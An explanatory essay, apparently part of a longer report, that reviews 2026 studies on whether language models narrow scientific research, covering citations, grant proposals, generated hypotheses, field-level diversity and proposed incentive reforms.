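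*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured the preference in references that ten models gave in four fields, counting only works that exist. The median number of citations to these works ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, roughly 4 to 23 times the medians for the four fields, which were between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of the works were free to read, which may reflect what the models saw in training.

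Part of this gap would also appear in reference lists compiled by people. Suppose a field has nine papers with one citation each and a tenth with 91. The median paper has one citation, but 91 of the 100 references are to the tenth. If the field medians cover all papers rather than the ones scientists choose to cite, they are too low a baseline. Removing invented references may also widen the gap, because a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right. In the audit, the two models that invented references most often also had the lowest median citations among their real references, perhaps because they tried to cite more obscure works.

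Different language models also seem to favour the same works. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports evidence of this "citation monoculture". If it exists, scientists would gain little variety by using different chatbots, and following the chatbots' suggestions would make citations even more unequal.

These findings conflict with those of Kusumegi and colleagues only if scientists put many of the suggested references in their papers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured popularity by averaging the logarithm of each cited work's citation count. On that scale, if one reference in twenty came from a model and had ten times the usual number of citations, the typical citation count for the whole list would rise by about 12%, but they found a slight fall. So it seems that either scientists who used language models up to mid-2024 took few such references from them, or something else offset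 the effect.

The tools also differ. A chatbot answering from memory is most likely to name works that appeared often in its training text. A search tool such as Bing Chat looks for pages that match a question, and can find a relevant chapter in a rarely cited book. Many chatbots now search the web, which could make the results from memory less relevant, but a search tool may still rank popular papers first.

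### Grant proposals

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined proposals to two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two large research universities gave them the confidential texts of about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones. They also used the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 11 August 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

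Qian and colleagues estimated language-model use with the same kind of word comparison as Kusumegi and colleagues. Use rose sharply from 2023, but many abstracts showed almost no sign of a model, while another group clustered around estimated use in 10% to 15% of sentences.

To measure how distinctive a proposal was, they placed its abstract in the SPECTER 2.0 space and calculated its average cosine distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked each year's grants from 0 to 100, with 100 the most distinctive. Unlike knowledge extent, this average does not depend on one remote document.

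The table compares grants with high language-model use (the 75th percentile) and low use (the 25th percentile). The researchers adjusted for year, field and funding amount, and compared each scientist's grants with one another.

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
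| Papers from an award | No clear difference | About 5% more |

Proposals with more signs of language model use were also less distinctive at both agencies, whether or not they won funding. At NIH, the additional papers were mostly not highly cited. The researchers found no clear increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

Comparing scientists with themselves is a strength because the result can't be explained by cautious people being both more conventional and more inclined to use chatbots. But the same person may use a chatbot for a routine proposal and write an ambitious one without help, and the comparison cannot correct for that. It also relies on people with more than one grant, so the 1,600 NSF proposals provide little evidence. The lack of a clear effect on NSF funding is therefore weak evidence that no effect exists.

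The main difficulty is that the estimates of language-model use and of distinctiveness both come from the abstract's wording. A chatbot could make a proposal look more like past awards by replacing the scientist's unusual phrases with standard ones, even if the idea stayed the same. Qian and colleagues got nearly the same estimates of language-model use after removing 139 promotional words, but that check did not test the estimates of distinctiveness, which depend on where the abstracts lie in the embedding space.

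They could have run a much better check with the data they had used to train their detector. GPT-3.5 had reduced 6,000 NSF abstracts from 2021 to bullet points and then expanded them into full abstracts again, so each pair describes the same project in different words. Placing both versions in the SPECTER 2.0 space would show how far rewriting alone lowers a proposal's rank. A drop of 5 points or more would be enough to explain the finding without assuming that the scientists had proposed more conventional research.

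Qian and colleagues suggest that the NIH results may arise because reviewers reward conventional ideas and chatbots help scientists supply them. But they did not test whether the less distinctive proposals were the ones that won. Clearer writing might have helped proposals win, or scientists might have spent more time, both with and without a chatbot, on the proposals they thought most likely to succeed.

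In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study, wondered whether "tomorrow's scientific portfolio becomes less adventurous". Ranks can't show this because they average about 50 every year, even if all the grants have moved closer together. Yearly averages of the original distances would show whether the agencies' funding as a whole has become more conventional.

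### Ideas from reasoning and non-reasoning models

James Evans, a co-author of the *Nature* study, also helped run the largest test so far of research ideas from language models. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 recent preprints, about two-thirds of them in biology and most of the rest in medicine. For each preprint, a language model extracted the research question, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave only the question and background to 26 models and asked them for hypotheses.

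They sent each author five of the resulting ideas, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. They had spent months or years on the same question, so they were unusually well placed to judge. They also had a stake in the result, because they had proposed hypotheses of their own.

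Nineteen of the models answered directly, as GPT-4o does. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other two were "deep research" systems, which can search the web and write reports. Bao and colleagues measured how similar the hypotheses for the same paper were. The models that answered directly produced ideas so similar that the researchers call them a "hivemind". Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas, and model size alone did not explain the difference. Ideas from models made by the same company were no more alike than ideas from models made by different companies.

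So the concern that everyone's chatbot will suggest the same idea was better founded for early chatbots than for reasoning models. Scientists in late 2026 are using newer systems than any of the 26, and the comparison gives some reason to expect more varied ideas from these newer systems. It does not show that the systems' ideas are as varied as those of scientists. Bao and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about that, and their data are not well suited to the question because each paper contains only one team's hypotheses, not what other teams would have proposed for the same problem.

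The test also gave every model a question that a scientist had already chosen, so it measures how models answer questions more than how they choose them. A model could suggest varied hypotheses about a given protein and still recommend the same protein to every scientist who asked for a topic.

All the models, even those that could search the web, rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that an effect does not exist (for example, "this gene has no influence on the disease"). Scientists do not propose many either, but every model proposed fewer. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the scientific literature, in which positive results are much easier to publish.

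The ratings suggest that scientists' own choices can narrow research too. On a nine-point scale, each extra point for an idea's probability of being true raised a scientist's willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Given a wide range of ideas from a reasoning model, the scientists would tend to pick the safe ones. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. This preference makes each scientist less adventurous, but it could keep scientists working on different topics, because two people with different interests would choose different suggestions from the same list.

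### What scientists ask ChatGPT

How much this matters depends on whether scientists let chatbots choose their research questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Shan and Chatterji work at OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there.

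Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But 68% of the scientists had also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the study. To count, a scientist had to send at least three such messages during the study, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). It also gave a breakdown of the messages about ideas:

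| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked for help with a specific question | About 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | About 36% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose a research question | About 23% |
| Something else | About 6% |

In about seven messages out of ten, the scientist supplied the starting point. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose something when they were still exploring possible directions. Those requests could have a disproportionate effect, since one early suggestion may determine years of work, while many later messages only improve the details.

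Scientists also ask ChatGPT to evaluate their ideas, but when Bao and colleagues had models and scientists rate the same hypotheses, the correlation between their ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models scored most ideas somewhat above the middle of the scale, so their ratings did little to separate promising ideas from poor ones. A scientist who relied on such ratings would choose almost arbitrarily, though not necessarily in favor of more conventional ideas.

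The OpenAI data can't show whether ChatGPT suggested similar topics to different scientists because, to protect privacy, software sorted the messages into categories and the researchers never read them. The participants had also chosen to join the programme and were probably keener on AI than most scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s news coverage, reports a warning from Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, that using AI to find ideas might concentrate research on the same popular topics. Liao said it was still unknown how many ideas from AI end up in published papers.

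### Medicine and social science since ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues also looked for effects on whole fields. They took 38,863,847 papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025 and placed them in the SPECTER 2.0 space. For each year, they calculated the centre of each field and the average distance of its papers from that centre. This measure includes all papers, whether or not they used AI, so it is a more direct test of whether a field has narrowed.

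After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the centre of each field moved away from its 2010 position faster, especially in medicine. The space that medical papers covered first expanded and then contracted. Bao and colleagues measured this by the yearly growth in average distance. The contraction doesn't establish that medicine covers less ground than it did before ChatGPT. If the distance went from 10 to 10.4 and then to 10.2, for example, it would still be larger than at the start.

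They also counted papers whose abstracts contain no null result. The share of such papers had been falling, possibly because of reforms that encourage scientists to publish negative findings, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared. The rise matches the models' tendency not to propose null hypotheses. However, a chatbot polishing an abstract might drop a negative finding that remains in the paper.

Bao and colleagues attribute these changes to language models, but their evidence is mostly timing. Other things changed in the same years, including the amount of COVID-19 research, which rose and then declined. There is also no comparison group to show what medicine would have looked like without chatbots.

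Chatbots could even have produced the pattern in medicine by changing how scientists write without changing what they study. Suppose a field's papers differ only in style, measured on a scale from 0 (a scientist's own wording) to 1 (a chatbot's wording).

| Share of abstracts that a chatbot rewrote | Centre of the field | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.32 |
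| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.32 |

As more abstracts are rewritten, the centre moves steadily away from its old position. The spread first grows, because the field now contains two styles, and then shrinks as one style takes over. If the rewritten abstracts are also more alike than the originals were, the spread starts to shrink before half of the abstracts have changed. Nobody has measured how much of the change in medicine comes from style, but the concern is realistic. Bekkerman and colleagues found an apparent fall in diversity in the health and life sciences, and standard passages explained much of it. They concluded that the effect of language models on research as a whole "remains limited".

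### Where the results agree and conflict

Like the *Nature* study, the studies of grants and of medicine found that work with more AI involvement, or from a period with more of it, lies closer together or closer to earlier work. The three findings are not independent, because all three studies measured distance with SPECTER 2.0 and used only abstracts, or titles and abstracts, the parts of a document that a chatbot can most easily restyle. Evans is also an author of two of the three.

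The main evidence in the other direction comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who used reading records and reference lists. Changes in wording affect this evidence less, because a chatbot's style cannot change the type or age of a cited work. However, the evidence covers what scientists consult, not what they choose to study. It also ends in June 2024, while the grants and the medical papers run to 2025.

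Both sets of results could be right. A scientist might use an AI search tool to find a neglected book, then have a chatbot describe the project in the same terms as last year's successful proposals. The sources would be more varied and the proposal would look more conventional, but the research question would be the same.

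## Whether narrowing harms science, and what might counter it

Hao and colleagues argue that science would be worse off if AI narrowed its range of topics, though that may not be so. They compare scientists to climbers who all take the same route up the same popular mountain, where the route is the known method and the summit is the expected answer. Few people then look for other mountains, some of which may be higher. Hao and colleagues call this "collective hill-climbing" and warn that it could leave science stuck on local maxima.

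A local maximum is an answer that is better than anything close to it, but not the best there is. Suppose nine battery designs lie along a line, each a small change from the one before:

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

A team that starts at design 2 and keeps moving to a better neighbour will stop at design 3, with a score of 6. Ten more teams that start at design 2 will also stop at design 3. A single team that starts at design 6 will reach the best design, with a score of 10.

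Hao and colleagues concede that crowding has benefits. Scientists who work on the same question can replicate and extend one another's results, and practical solutions may come sooner. If each team has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of five teams solves it is 67%. But a tenth team adds less than 3 percentage points, while it would have a 20% chance on an equally hard problem that nobody else was studying. Joining the other nine is the better choice only if their problem is worth at least seven times as much, which might be true of a vaccine during an epidemic. If all ten teams use the same method on the same data, their chances are not independent and the tenth adds even less.

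Replication also helps only if someone notices that two results agree or conflict. If Hao and colleagues are right that scientists who build on AI papers engage less with one another, replication will help less.

The argument also assumes that no other scientists are exploring. AI papers make up less than 1% of the collection, so crowding among them could trap a whole field only if they are far more common there or draw other scientists away from their own questions.

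### Disruption scores

If AI papers mostly refine what is already known, the way later scientists cite them should show it. The disruption score is meant to measure this. The usual formula is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the paper instead of its predecessors, and a score of −1 means that everyone cites it along with them.

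AI papers scored lower than others in a comparison of 23.2 million papers. Hao and colleagues conclude from this that AI papers have more influence than others, but mostly by advancing or completing existing fields instead of starting new ones.

The formula may score AI papers too low because they often cite famous methods. Suppose 40 later papers cite a study without its references, 10 cite both, and 50 cite only the references. The score is (40 − 10)/100, or 0.30. Now suppose the study had also cited a well-known article on neural networks, which 20 of those 40 papers cite too, along with 100,000 other papers. The score becomes (20 − 30)/100,100, or almost zero, although the study's findings are the same. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that most AI papers cite computer science, so this effect could account for much of the gap. Recalculating the scores without references to methods would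 show how much.

Even an accurate low score would not show that science is harmed, because a paper that completes a field can be more useful than one that opens a new field.

### Whether broader subfields do better

Hao and colleagues also tested whether a wide range of topics is good for research. They divided the papers they studied into 252 subfields and, for each era of AI, compared each subfield's knowledge extent with the average citations and disruption scores of its papers. Almost all the correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The researchers infer that diversity doesn't hold a subfield back and that it "likely offers more opportunities" for advancing knowledge.

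The correlations support the claim that diversity does no harm. If spreading over many topics weakened a subfield, broad subfields should have had fewer citations or lower disruption scores, and they didn't. But narrow subfields did no worse than broad ones either, so someone could cite the same correlations to argue that narrowing does no damage. To show that diversity helps, the researchers would have needed a positive correlation, and they didn't find a clear one.

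A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a benefit either. With 252 subfields, chance can move a correlation by about 0.12 up or down, so a measured value of 0.05 is compatible with a true value of 0.17. Correlation also misses relationships that rise and then fall. If subfields with low, medium and high breadth scored 1, 3 and 1, the correlation would be zero even though medium breadth was best. Average citations per paper also can't measure discoveries that nobody made, which are the main loss in the local-maximum argument.

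The test also weakens the researchers' argument from disruption scores. If narrowness made research less disruptive, narrow subfields should have had lower scores. They didn't, so the low scores of AI papers probably have some other cause. A more informative test would follow the same subfields over several decades to see whether those that narrowed went on to produce fewer new lines of research.

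The case that narrowing harms science depends mainly on the local-maximum argument, which is plausible but untested in this study. The proposed remedies are still worth considering, because some would be useful even if AI had not narrowed science.

### AI that gathers data and looks for surprises

Hao and colleagues want scientists to keep using AI. The AI in their data mostly processes existing information, and they call for systems that also expand "sensory and experimental capacity", so that scientists can observe and test things they could not before. Their reason is that major discoveries have most often followed new ways of seeing nature. If AI papers gather where data are plentiful, collecting data on neglected questions would also directly address the cause of the narrowing.

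The University of Chicago's summary of the study adds the idea of using predictive models to find surprising results. For example, a model trained on known alloys can predict the melting points of new ones. Scientists would then look for alloys whose measured melting points are far from the predictions, because these reveal gaps in current knowledge.

However, measurement errors can also look like surprising results. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 alloys, its instrument gives wrong readings for ten, and two others behave unexpectedly. Ten of the twelve surprises are mistakes, and someone has to repeat all twelve measurements to find the two that matter. A search for surprises will also stay close to existing data unless scientists gather new kinds, because a prediction can be shown to be wrong only where someone has taken a measurement.

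Evans and Duede argue in *After science*, a 2025 essay in *Science*, that people's ability to control nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it. This could weaken the curiosity that leads scientists to new questions. Few developers have tried to build curiosity into scientific algorithms, and how to do so is an open problem. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose a research programme to turn aims such as curiosity and surprise into goals that a computer can pursue.

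Language models may already be improving, since reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses than earlier chatbots did. But more varied hypotheses will not widen the range of research unless scientists have time to test them.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Hall cautions that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

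These answers suggest that ideas are becoming less scarce than the means to test them, which supports the call for more experimental capacity. But experiments are not the main limit for everyone. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking AI's output also takes time, and 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on it.

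A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when scientists are testing more. A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a year and tests eight adds two to its backlog. If AI raises those numbers to 20 and 12, the laboratory adds eight a year while testing 50% more than before.

A longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily more varied. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas and more ambition. If scientists pick the safest ideas from a long list, running more experiments will mostly produce more safe results.

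James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Robots could therefore also narrow research, by drawing scientists towards whatever can be tested cheaply. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, but validating ideas faster does not necessarily lead scientists to choose a wider range of them.

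### Papers as a genre

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes Programmable Mutter, puts more of the blame on academic careers. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, he describes science as both a process of discovery and a system for paying and promoting the people who do it. That system rewards discovery imperfectly. Discovery is unpredictable and scientists need jobs, so when someone finds a kind of paper that gets through peer review, others copy its method, type of data and style of argument as a package, much as musicians copy a hit song until it becomes a genre.

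Farrell's example is the survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compare the answers. Political science journals increasingly want evidence about causes, which is hard to get from real events but easy to get from a survey experiment. Farrell thinks this has led to a flood of mediocre papers, but admits that many colleagues would disagree.

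Language models are very good at reproducing genres, so Farrell expects them to speed this process up. Shortly before Farrell wrote, the political scientist Andy Hall used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to replicate one of his own earlier papers. Hall suggested that one academic could use it to write thousands of empirical papers a year. Farrell thinks replication is a good use of the tool, because the work is important but brings little prestige. He worries that scientists will use the same ability to produce endless variations on popular questions.

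Genres are useful up to a point. Papers that use the same method are easier to compare, and researchers can later pool them to answer a larger question. Farrell agrees that science needs some coordination, and does not think the loss of variety is inevitable. Autotune probably made pop music blander on average, but some musicians used it to make new sounds.

Farrell offers this as an incomplete theory, and the *Nature* study does not test it. The theory's strength is that it explains why scientists might crowd together even where data are not especially plentiful. Vincent Larivière, who disputed Evans's claim about online journals in 2008, makes a similar complaint about incentives. In *AI research papers are getting better, and it's a big problem* (Dzieza, 2026), Larivière argues that measuring productivity by the number of papers pushes scientists towards small problems that are sure to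 yield something publishable. Larivière wants science to change what it rewards, while Farrell's essay proposes no particular reform.

### More papers or better papers

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, has in mind a reform that follows from a mathematical model in a paper he co-wrote, *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors assume that language models save time at almost no cost and add no mistakes, so any problem in the model comes from how scientists respond to the time saved.

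The model draws on the theory of how animals look for food. A bird picking berries should leave a bush once the remaining berries are so sparse that it would get more by flying to another bush. In the same way, a scientist should stop improving a paper when another day on it would add less than an average day of research.

Each project begins with a discovery phase, after which the scientist learns how valuable the project could be. The scientist then drops it or develops it. Development includes required work, such as making figures and formatting references, and optional work, such as follow-up experiments. Optional work captures more of the project's potential value, but with diminishing returns. The scientist tries to maximise

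average value obtained per project / average time spent per project

Suppose every project is equally valuable and b months of optional work capture a share 1 − e^(−b) of its value. One month then captures 63% and two months capture 86%. At first, discovery and required work together take four months. The best choices are:

| | Months per paper | Papers a year | Share of value captured | Total value a year |
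|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.9 | 2.0 | 86% | 1.7 |
| Discovery and required work take two months | 3.5 | 3.4 | 78% | 2.7 |
| Optional work goes twice as fast | 5.2 | 2.3 | 91% | 2.1 |

If AI shortens discovery or required work, scientists' time becomes more valuable, so they give up more when they spend it polishing a finished paper. As a result, they write more papers, but less thorough ones. If AI instead speeds up the optional work, papers become more thorough. Duede and colleagues prove that these results hold in general, for projects of differing value.

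They also find that faster discovery makes scientists pickier about which projects to publish, because starting again takes less time. But speeding up the required work makes scientists less picky, because weaker results become worth writing up. They summarise the overall effect as doing "more, less well", which is too sweeping, since one of their three cases shows the opposite.

Which case is most common is an empirical question. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who used language models posted more preprints, though other researchers dispute that association. They also found that complex writing, once a sign of a better paper, was now associated with weaker ones. Evans, who edits two journals, told *China Science Daily* that submissions had increased ninefold and that more than 90% of them were low-quality AI output (Li Huiyu, 2026, *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”*). This fits the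 prediction of more papers and less care, but many of those submissions may come from people who would not otherwise have written a paper, a case the model does not cover.

Bergstrom blames the incentives more than the technology. Universities reward long lists of publications, and language models help people lengthen them. Bergstrom would judge tenure candidates on their five best papers, regardless of how many they have published, which would remove the reason to produce papers in bulk.

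Joshua Gans, whose models suggest that AI can make research either more or less adventurous, replied in the same article that language models make researchers more productive. Researchers can choose whether to use them, and can still refine a project. Gans added that the extra output may justify less polishing.

The model of Duede and colleagues supports Gans on this last point. In their example, each paper captures less of its potential value when the early stages go faster, but the total value per year rises from 1.7 to 2.7. Saving time always raises the total in the model, so any harm has to come from something outside it, such as the time reviewers and readers spend on the extra papers, or a gap between what helps a career and what helps science. These problems are real, and they are the better argument for Bergstrom's reform. Gans's point about choice is weaker, because universities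 reward long publication lists, and a scientist who takes extra care will have a shorter one than competitors who don't.

### Whether any proposal would widen the range of topics

No study has tested whether these proposals would lead scientists to a wider range of topics. Duede and colleagues do not include topics in their model, so it does not predict that AI will narrow science or that better incentives will broaden it. Faster discovery might even widen the range of topics, because a scientist who can check an idea that is unlikely to work in a week can try several and drop the failures.

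Judging people on their best work could encourage risk. Suppose one scientist does ten safe projects, each producing a paper worth 5. Another does ten risky ones, each with a 20% chance of a paper worth 20 and otherwise no paper.

| | Safe projects | Risky projects (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 10 | 2 |
| Value of all papers | 50 | 40 |
| Value of the best five | 25 | about 40 |

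The safe scientist produces more papers, with a higher total value, but the risky one's best five are usually better. Risky projects need not be on neglected topics, though, and many scientists could choose the same one. If committees also used citations to identify the best papers, they would favour AI papers, whose advantage is greatest among the most cited, and the reform could increase the concentration it was meant to reduce.

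Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards affect crowding. In the gem-hunting game of Hoelzemann and colleagues, knowing about a fairly good option reduced exploration, except when only one player could profit from each mountain. But the game was short and played online, and making scientific credit more exclusive could also discourage replication, which Hao and colleagues count as a benefit of crowding.

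The proposal for new kinds of data has better support, which comes from the Kinect camera and AlphaFold. Both gave scientists information that had been expensive or unavailable, and some research broadened after their release, though neither tool was designed to diversify science. However, AlphaFold may also have narrowed experimental work on protein structures by drawing it towards familiar proteins.
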